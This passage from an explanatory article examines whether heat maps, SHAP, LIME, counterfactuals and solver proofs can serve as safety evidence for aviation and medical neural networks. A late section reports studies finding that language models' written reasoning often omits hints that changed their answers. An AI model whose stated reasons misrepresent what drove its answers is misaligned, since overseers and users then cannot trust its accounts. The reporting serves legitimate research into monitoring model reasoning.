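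The team compared several types of model on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827, and a decision tree 0.808. The team chose the network even though the other two are easier to interpret, recorded this trade-off in the safety argument, and applied three explanation methods.

The team used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular prediction, to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained with these patients had wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to have the tube removed. Three of the patients who had needed the tube back were among the 15 training examples that most harmed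 this prediction, and the team left the whole group out of the final training data.

DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, then scored the inputs, and the scores were averaged over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation and the oxygen concentration supplied scored highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. These results agreed with clinicians' expectations and a published checklist. However, an average could hide a group of patients for whom the network relies on age. Agreement with expectations is also weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that gave a plausible ranking regardless of what the network computed would pass the same check.

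To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues searched for counterfactuals, which are small changes to a patient's data that reverse the prediction. For one 78-year-old patient, every counterfactual they found changed at least five of the 25 inputs. They take this to show that the prediction is robust for that patient, but they say that one patient is not enough and mark the robustness claim as unfinished. Even for this patient, the search may have missed a counterfactual that changes fewer inputs.

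The influence analysis is the best supported of the three, although it began with a single patient. It led to a decision about training data that others can check by comparing the two networks on new patients, without relying on the influence scores. The claims about medical relevance and robustness depend much more on the explanations being correct.

Jia and colleagues rely on established software practices, not explanation methods, to show that the software is correctly built. They conclude that explanations are useful evidence but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety, and that approval would often also require clinical trials.

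### Five tests

The weak points in the heat-map argument, together with the problems that Ward, Habli and Jia's team identified, suggest five tests for an explanation offered as evidence:

- It supports a stated claim.
- Its fidelity is known.
- It covers the operating domain and not a few chosen cases.
- It is repeatable.
- The tool that makes it can be trusted.

A safety claim has to be specific enough for an explanation to contradict it. A heat map could refute "at least 95% of the heat map's weight falls on the runway", but not "the network is understandable". The developer should write the claim down before generating any explanations, because people can find a reassuring interpretation of almost any heat map.

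The maker has to measure fidelity without relying on whether the explanation looks sensible. For example, engineers could erase the highlighted part of a photograph and see how far the estimated corner moves. Fidelity doesn't have to be perfect if the argument allows for the errors. But there is no settled way to measure fidelity. Jia and colleagues cite two published evaluations that reached different conclusions about whether a basic gradient method was any good.

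Coverage depends on how the maker selects the cases to explain. A few handpicked heat maps show only that some good ones exist. The maker needs to select cases by a rule that is fixed in advance and covers the whole operational design domain.

An explanation is repeatable if a second team, given the same network and image, gets the same result. Some methods test random variations of an input, so the maker must record the random settings and show that other settings lead to the same conclusion. Explanations should usually also stay similar for nearly identical images, but if the network's output changes sharply between two such images, a faithful explanation should change as well. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want both faithfulness and stability measured, because explanations can create a false sense of understanding.

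### When does the explanation tool need qualification?

Aviation already establishes trust in software tools through tool qualification, the process by which a maker gains certification credit for using a tool. DO-330, published alongside DO-178C in 2011, covers this process. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a user group of the standards bodies, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Compilers normally don't need it, because tests of the finished software check their output.

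The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the harm a fault in the tool could cause. The levels below follow the FAA's software guidance.

| Possible effect of a faulty tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, and the maker also used its results to drop other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
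| Misses an error in the one check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that dropping other checks calls for more rigour at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors. A maker that drops one is trusting the tool to have caught everything that check would have found.

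These criteria predate most current explanation tools, but they apply fairly directly to the landing aid. Engineers who only look for faults in heat maps claim no credit, so their tool needs no qualification. If the maker cites the heat maps as evidence that the network has no unintended behaviour, and nobody checks them independently, the tool would need TQL-5. If the maker also used them to justify testing fewer images of unusual airport surroundings, the tool would need TQL-4 at levels A and B. EASA's initial limit on assurance levels makes this last case unlikely to arise soon in Europe.

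Some researchers use explanations during training to penalise a network for relying on the wrong part of an image. A faulty explanation tool could then introduce an error into the network, so the stricter levels would apply unless the maker independently verified the trained network. A program that computes explanations in flight is airborne software, so it has to meet DO-178C itself.

EASA applied the same principle to AI-based tools in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. Organisations may not need to qualify a tool if they fully and independently verify its output, but they should qualify it if they rely on unverified output in safety-related work. More detailed rules may come from the draft standard ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the open-source safety project ELISA.

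TQL-5 is fairly undemanding. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes it as a black-box approach that requires no records of the tool's development. The user writes requirements for the tool and tests whether it meets them. But Pothon notes that DO-330 also requires the user to check that these requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, which is difficult for an explanation tool.

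Suppose the tool must calculate how much each corner would move if each pixel changed slightly. An engineer can test this easily, but a tool could do it perfectly and still fail to reveal that the network relies on an access road. "Highlight every object the network relies on" is a more relevant requirement, but testing it requires networks for which the right answer is known. The maker could train some with a deliberate shortcut, such as a painted square beside every runway, and count how often the tool exposes it. Qualifying the tool properly would therefore also require measuring its fidelity.

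### How many explanations are enough?

Suppose reviewers inspect heat maps for photographs drawn at random from the conditions the landing aid will meet in service. They record a fault whenever a heat map shows the network relying on something beside the runway. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent heat maps all look clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the fault rate:

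$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean heat maps the bound is 0.99%, or about one fault in a hundred. Stricter rates need proportionally larger samples.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean explanations needed | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
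| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 50,000 hours, or 28 working years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 50 million hours, or 28,000 working years |

By the same rule, showing a rate below one failure in a billion flight hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, a hundred times the figure for a hazardous failure. A sample of 300 heat maps, or even 30,000, is far too small to meet that standard, although reviewing a heat map is much quicker than flying for an hour.

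A bound on faulty explanations also can't be converted into a bound on failures per flight hour, because a network can rely on an access road and still place the corner correctly, or use only the runway and place it wrongly.

When a safety target can be checked with a feasible number of trials, direct testing is usually the better way to show that it has been met. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. Losing the warning is a minor failure, and the safety analysis allows the learned component about two failures in 10,000 flights from missed signs. Showing this would take roughly 15,000 independent trial flights without a failure. Reviewing 15,000 heat maps would be a less direct way to find out whether the component misses signs. Explanations are more useful when the output is right for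 the wrong reason, as with the access road.

The 1% figure for 300 heat maps also assumes that the photographs are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If they are successive frames from three approaches, they are closer to three independent samples than to 300, and the bound for three is 63%. Independent photographs can still include too few examples of a rare condition. If low sun occurs on one approach in a hundred, about three of the 300 photographs will show it, but a 1% bound for low sun alone requires about 300 photographs of it.

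The bound also depends on fidelity. If reviewers using the heat maps catch only half of the real faults, 300 clean maps give a bound of about 2%. If they catch one in ten, the bound is about 10%. If the method cannot show this type of fault at all, no number of clean maps is enough. The planted shortcuts used to test the tool could also be used to estimate this detection rate, though real shortcuts may be harder to spot.

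A single fault among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. More importantly, the engineers would probably retrain the network to remove the fault. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model, so the reviewers would have to start again with a new sample.

### Proof, support and fault-finding

How strictly an explanation must meet the five tests depends on whether it is used as direct proof that the system is safe, to support other evidence, or to find faults during development.

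| Test | Direct proof of safety | Support for other evidence | Fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | A safety requirement for the whole component | A narrower claim that other evidence leaves open | None needed beyond a suspected fault |
| Known fidelity | Exact, or with a proven limit on the error | Measured, with missed faults allowed for in the argument | Good enough to be worth the engineers' time |
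| Coverage | Every input in the operational design domain | A random sample, with enough cases from each important condition | One case can be enough |
| Repeatability | Required | Required, including under different random settings | Engineers must be able to reproduce the fault, though not the explanation |
| Trusted tool | Qualified, or its output independently checked | The same, if the maker claims credit for the result | No qualification needed |

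Sampled heat maps cannot be direct proof, however good the method, because they leave most inputs unexamined. Only an explanation of the whole model could be direct proof, for example a mathematical proof about its behaviour, or the model itself if it is simple enough to read in full. In the ventilator study, the influence analysis was used to find faults. The counterfactuals were meant as supporting evidence but did not meet the coverage test.

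Fault-finding has the lowest requirements because engineers can confirm a suspected fault without trusting the explanation. If a heat map suggests that the network relies on an access road, they can remove the road from the photograph and see whether the predicted corner moves. If it doesn't, they have lost an afternoon of work.

This works only for faults that the explanation reveals. Suppose engineers study heat maps for a year, fix five shortcuts and find no more. The lack of further findings doesn't support a claim in the safety case that none remain, because the engineers chose which images to examine and nobody measured how many shortcuts they missed. To support that claim, the maker would need to review a fresh random sample from the final network, using a method whose detection rate it had measured.

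## Do the most common explanation methods describe what the model really does?

How many faults an explanation method misses depends on what it calculates. The best-known feature attribution methods, gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP, produce scores that measure different things. This is easy to forget because the scores look alike when engineers draw them as heat maps.

### How the methods calculate their scores

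Gradient saliency measures how far an output would move if one input changed by a tiny amount. In the landing aid, let $\hat{c}$ be the horizontal position that the network estimates for a corner, and let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$. The pixel's score is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{c}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

During training, software works backwards through the network's layers to find how each weight affects the error. An engineer can run the same procedure on the finished network to find how each pixel affects the network's output for the corner. One backward pass gives a score for every pixel.

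A gradient only describes very small changes. Suppose the network relies heavily on the painted threshold, but the paint is so bright that dimming it slightly makes no difference. The gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the threshold would ruin the estimate. A variant called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the real photograph:

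$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the maps from many noisy copies of the photograph. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, which gives a cleaner map. Occlusion uses no gradients. In an example in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a plain rectangle slides across a photograph of a helicopter, and the map records how far the network's confidence drops at each position.

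LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the network with a much simpler model around one photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of connected pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
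5. Use the linear model's coefficients as the patches' scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

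Input $i$'s score is the average change in the output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

### A worked example

A small hypothetical model predicts the landing network's error, in pixels, when it locates a corner. The model has three yes-or-no inputs: haze ($h$), low sun ($s$) and long distance ($d$).

$$f = 1 + h + s + 2hd + 3hsd$$

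The model predicts an error of 1 pixel with none of the three conditions and 8 pixels with all three, and SHAP divides the extra 7 pixels among them. The calculation needs a rule for inputs that are still unknown, and the simplest is to treat them as absent. The model then predicts an error of 2 pixels for haze alone, 2 for low sun alone, 1 for distance alone, 3 for haze and sun, 4 for haze and distance, and 2 for sun and distance. Each row below shows how much each condition adds to the error when the conditions are introduced in that row's order.

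| Order | Haze | Low sun | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, sun, distance | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Haze, distance, sun | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sun, haze, distance | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sun, distance, haze | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance, haze, sun | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Distance, sun, haze | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **3** | **2** | **2** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For haze:

$$\phi_h = \tfrac{1}{3}(2-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(8-2) = 3$$

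The scores add up to exactly 7, but they don't show what would happen if one condition changed. If the aircraft were closer, in the same haze and low sun, the predicted error would fall by 5 pixels, from 8 to 3, although distance has a score of only 2.

Other methods give different numbers for the same prediction:

| Method | Haze | Low sun | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, treating the inputs as continuous | 6 | 4 | 5 |
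| LIME-style linear fit, all eight combinations weighted equally | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| SHAP, unknown conditions treated as absent | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP, unknown conditions averaged as equally likely | 2.13 | 1.38 | 1.63 |

All four methods rank haze first, but they differ on whether distance matters more than low sun. The arithmetic is correct in all four. In this example, the gradient equals the effect of removing each condition because the formula is linear in each input taken separately, which is rarely true of a neural network. When all three conditions are present, the linear fit predicts an error of 6 pixels but the model gives 8, so the fit is wrong even for the case it explains.

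With three inputs, SHAP requires the model's output for eight sets of inputs. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, and the landing aid's photographs have 262,144 pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is intractable in general, so a common tool, KernelSHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of sets. A heat map of these estimates therefore has sampling error and also misses whatever the exact scores would miss.

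### Scrambling the network

A heat map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage.

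Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised the network's layers, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a bird photograph, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but positive and negative scores had changed places. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

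The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each image, while the gradient maps changed substantially.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither the network nor its training data. This is especially dangerous for the landing aid because a runway is mostly strong, straight edges. Guided backpropagation would probably produce a convincing outline of a runway even for a network with random weights, and a reviewer might well approve it.

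The test in *Sanity Checks* can rule out a method but cannot show that one is accurate, because a map could change completely with every new set of weights and be wrong each time. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test can also rule out a method unfairly, because the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map differed clearly from the one for a random network. When a picture contains a single object, almost any map will fall on it, so the comparison is less informative. A maker who runs this test should therefore choose photographs where right and wrong explanations would look different, such as those with an access road beside the runway.

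Cima and colleagues summarised the 2018 results in a report for EASA. EASA refers makers to this report for examples of saliency maps, but it also includes a reason to distrust some of them.

### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are "complete", meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score depends only on that input's contribution.

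When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's score. Suppose a model predicts the corner error from the height of the sun. At today's height it predicts 3 pixels, and its average prediction over the baseline is also 3. The score is the difference, zero, whether the predicted error is rising steeply at that height, falling steeply or not changing. The same happens in linear models, for which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP score as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the input's weight times its distance from its average. An input at its average value therefore scores zero, however large its weight.

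The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Choose any behaviour near the case of interest and any score for the input in question, and some model will have both. This requires a flexible type of model, which ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline that includes values outside the immediate neighbourhood. Anyone who uses the score to tell two behaviours apart then faces this limit:

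$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, and the theorem does not guarantee a better result.

This worst case covers every model of a given type, including models that no training process would produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, and picked 20 test examples from each dataset. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's actual behavior with what the scores suggested. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that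 input at all.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it seems, because the team treated each pixel as a separate input. A reviewer of the landing aid would look at regions, such as the threshold or the access road, and the pixels in a region might be more informative together than individually. But the theorem also covers groups of inputs, so a maker who relies on regional scores would have to show by experiment that they work for that network.

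Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a narrow question and answering it by running the model many times. Suppose the question is whether changing an input by up to $\delta$ can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. Then $n$ random trials will detect the effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

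and will never raise a false alarm. For a 1% shift in the output, a 5% change in one input and $L = 1$, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. If ten inputs can vary together, the team puts the requirement at about 20,000 trials for 90%, and it grows exponentially with each further input.

Engineers could test the landing aid by making many different edits to the access road in its images and measuring how far the predicted corners move, without interpreting any scores. The same kind of check can confirm a suspected fault, and it works well once somebody has thought to test the road.

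### An irrelevant input at the top of the ranking

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize Shapley scores using examples small enough to check by hand. One is a model with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the model outputs 0. Switching any one of the other three inputs would change that output, but switching the first has no effect as long as those three stay at 0.

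Marques-Silva and Huang calculated the Shapley scores exactly, so there is no sampling error. The first input scores 0.172 and each of the others scores −0.120, so the input that has no bearing on this answer gets the largest score. This happens because Shapley scores average over all sixteen combinations of inputs. In some of those, such as when the second input is 1 and the third and fourth are 0, the first input does decide the outcome.

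They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one for at least one prediction. An irrelevant input scored highest of all for at least one prediction in 1.9% of the functions, but this happened in only 1,664 of more than a million predictions. Because the test covered all possible functions rather than trained models, the percentages are weak evidence of how often such rankings occur in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that these misleading rankings exist for any number of inputs.

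*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a later example with only two inputs. The model always outputs 1 when its first input is 1. When the first input is 0, one version of the model outputs −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second input. When both inputs are 1, the first input alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives the second input, which has no effect in that case, a score of 0.25.

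Defenders reply that Shapley scores and logical relevance are different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counters that people have justified Shapley scores by claiming that an input with no influence on a prediction scores zero, and that the examples disprove this claim. The formal property guarantees a zero only for an input that never affects any of the model's predictions, and the examples do not violate it. But many users want to know about one particular prediction. An investigator who reads a high score as "this input caused the error" could spend weeks on an input that could not have changed the outcome.

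Marques-Silva and his co-authors now blame the quantity that SHAP averages, the model's expected output, and would keep Shapley's formula. In a 2025 paper, they replace that quantity with a simpler test of whether a set of inputs is enough to guarantee the prediction. On ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, they found essentially no correlation between the resulting rankings and those of the standard SHAP tool. This result measures disagreement more than accuracy, because they judged SHAP against the new scores, which are exact only for a sample of inputs. The idea of a guaranteed explanation leads to formal methods, which need separate discussion.

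### Baselines and duplicate inputs

The choice of baseline can change an explanation even when the model and the method stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients gave different scores with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of average values. Switching between the two baselines could reverse the sign of the effect for most inputs.

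*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends the method. It argues that answers should differ between baselines because each baseline is used to ask a different question, and it faults people who don't state their baseline or who present one answer as the only correct one. With a black baseline, we ask roughly what distinguishes this photograph from darkness. With an average daytime approach as the baseline, we ask what makes this approach unusual. A certifier could accept either baseline, as long as the maker chose it before seeing the maps and could explain how it bears on the safety claim. But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that none of the existing baselines for Shapley scores is more broadly applicable than the others, so a maker cannot justify a baseline by calling it the standard choice.

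Correlated inputs make the choice harder. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the score, which fill in unknown inputs differently. Suppose a model uses visibility to predict the corner error and ignores cloud height, but low cloud and poor visibility usually occur together. The "conditional" version fills in values that fit the known ones, so it can give cloud height a substantial score because knowing it helps to guess the visibility. The "interventional" version draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones and gives cloud height zero, but it also runs the model on combinations of weather that hardly ever occur. The "baseline" version takes the unknown inputs from one fixed reference case. Engineers checking for unintended behaviour would usually want cloud height to score zero, since the model never uses it.

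*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and another, equally accurate model mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. Treating the two inputs as tied avoids this, but the ranking is then incomplete because it doesn't order every pair.

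Retraining a model on almost the same data can change the ranking while the test results hardly change. This matters less for aviation than for fields where companies retrain their models every week, because EASA approves one fixed network and a ranking can be faithful to that network. But it supports Jia and colleagues' advice to regenerate explanations after every update.

### Can heat maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

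An explanation would be most valuable to a certifier if it exposed a fault that no one had thought to test for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations could do this by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, the team added a hospital's text tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network estimating age could learn to look for the tag. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background. The team counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its other predictions to the class associated with that cue, and as normal if the rate was below 10%.

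When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, maps from the faulty hand X-ray networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily have concluded that a sound network was using a shortcut. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, and when a picture did not contain the tag or stripes, the maps did not clearly show that the network was faulty.

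The team then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who did not know about the planted cue, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who knew about the cue, the median was as low as 2 only for those using TCAV, a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance.

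In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in these similarity measures. In a toy version of the experiment, a "heat map" of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known cues, only slightly below the 1.000 of a perfect explanation. They proposed another measure that replaces the human reviewer with a second network. For each type of cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They then trained the second network to distinguish the two groups using heat maps from 70 models in each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 in each.

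The second network was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner of the picture, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise, where guessing would give 50%. Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot see it. Cardozo and colleagues describe the cue as unknown, which is true only in a limited sense because the second network had trained on labelled examples of it. A maker could build such a detector for access roads. Detecting shortcuts that nobody has imagined is a harder problem, which this experiment doesn't address. The pictures also showed simple shapes, which are very different from photographs of airports.

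### Faults found in real models

The most famous success of attribution is exposing a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, built this fault in deliberately. They selected training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then tested whether people could spot the problem from LIME's explanations. Cima and colleagues use the example to show how a saliency map can uncover faulty behaviour, but it shows that LIME can display a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

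In a medical case, heat maps came closer to revealing a new problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately from chest X-rays. The team already had reason to be suspicious, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Heat maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image, outside the lungs. The maps helped to identify what the networks were using, and the networks' much worse performance on X-rays from other hospitals showed that it mattered.

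Some faults are found by methods other than attribution. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. Badgeley and colleagues found this in 2019 by testing the network on patients matched for hospital and personal details, and it did no better than chance. A scanner can affect the whole image, so there may be no particular spot for a heat map to highlight. Haze, camera ageing and image compression could affect a landing aid in the same way.

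Attribution can also be useful when an independent result confirms it. Vinuesa and colleagues, who favour explainable AI for certification, describe work in which researchers used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then used those structures to guide a learning controller. The controller was very effective, which is evidence that the SHAP scores had identified something useful, and nobody had to judge whether the explanation looked sensible.

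### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models are attractive for cockpit assistants because they can state their reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier for a pilot to read than a heat map. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA selected ten AI systems from 50 submissions for a competition at its AI Days in Cologne. One was Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, whose name echoes a decision-making checklist for flight crews. The software helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the pilot makes the decisions and that the software is intended to let the crew trace its reasoning.

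"Traceable" has the same ambiguity as "valid" in EASA's EXP-17. It could mean that each statement links to a source the crew can check, such as a page of the manual. It could also mean that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the recommendation. If a language model writes the reasons, a claim of traceability in this second sense needs separate evidence.

To test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers can plant a cue, much as Adebayo's team did with images. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer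 models have since replaced both, so these figures don't directly apply to an assistant built in 2026.

The evaluation organisation METR replied later in 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that these hints were too easy, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them, the models almost always did so in their written reasoning.

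Both findings matter for an assistant that recommends where to divert. Comparing fuel, weather and runway length takes several steps, so the written reasoning may well reflect how the model compared them. A preference for the first airport listed requires no such steps and could influence the recommendation without appearing in the stated reasons. A maker can test for this by shuffling the list. If the recommendation changes while the stated reasons still cite only fuel and weather, those reasons are not a reliable account of how the assistant chose.

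## Can an explanation be proved correct?

Heat maps and stated reasons aren't guaranteed to be correct, so engineers have to test them by experiment. Some researchers instead base explanations on mathematical proofs. They use a solver, a program that works through a network's equations and can prove a statement for every input in a region, including untested ones.

### How a solver checks every input

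Most of the networks that solvers handle consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A toy network with one input might compute $f(t) = \text{ReLU}(t) + \text{ReLU}(-t)$, and an engineer might need to know that its output never exceeds 1.5 when $t$ is between −1 and 1. There are infinitely many values of $t$ in that range, so testing can't cover them all.

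The solver starts by calculating bounds. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose, because the two terms are never positive together. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $t$ is zero or more, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If $t$ is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. The output is at most 1 either way, which proves the claim for every $t$ in the range.

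This procedure, called branch and bound, ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the claim) or a timeout. Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow about $10^{90}$ combinations. Good bounds often, but not always, let the solver rule out most of these at once. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

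### From ACAS Xu to image networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises an aircraft whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its decision table takes up more than two gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, and its developers used it on early ACAS Xu networks.

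Those networks are still a standard test for solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks with 300 neurons each, and ten properties to check. One property is, roughly, that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

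A proof of such a property is direct evidence that the network meets a safety requirement. The proof is possible because the five inputs have physical meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can specify the region of inputs that the requirement covers. For a network that takes images as input, nobody can specify the region of pixel values that show a runway.

Solvers are now run on much larger networks. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, though a solver can run out of time on any of them.

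| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs | What the solver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turn advice |
| Collins Aerospace's estimator of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Limits on the estimate when some readings change |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same answer when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
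| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Same answer when between one pixel and all of them change |

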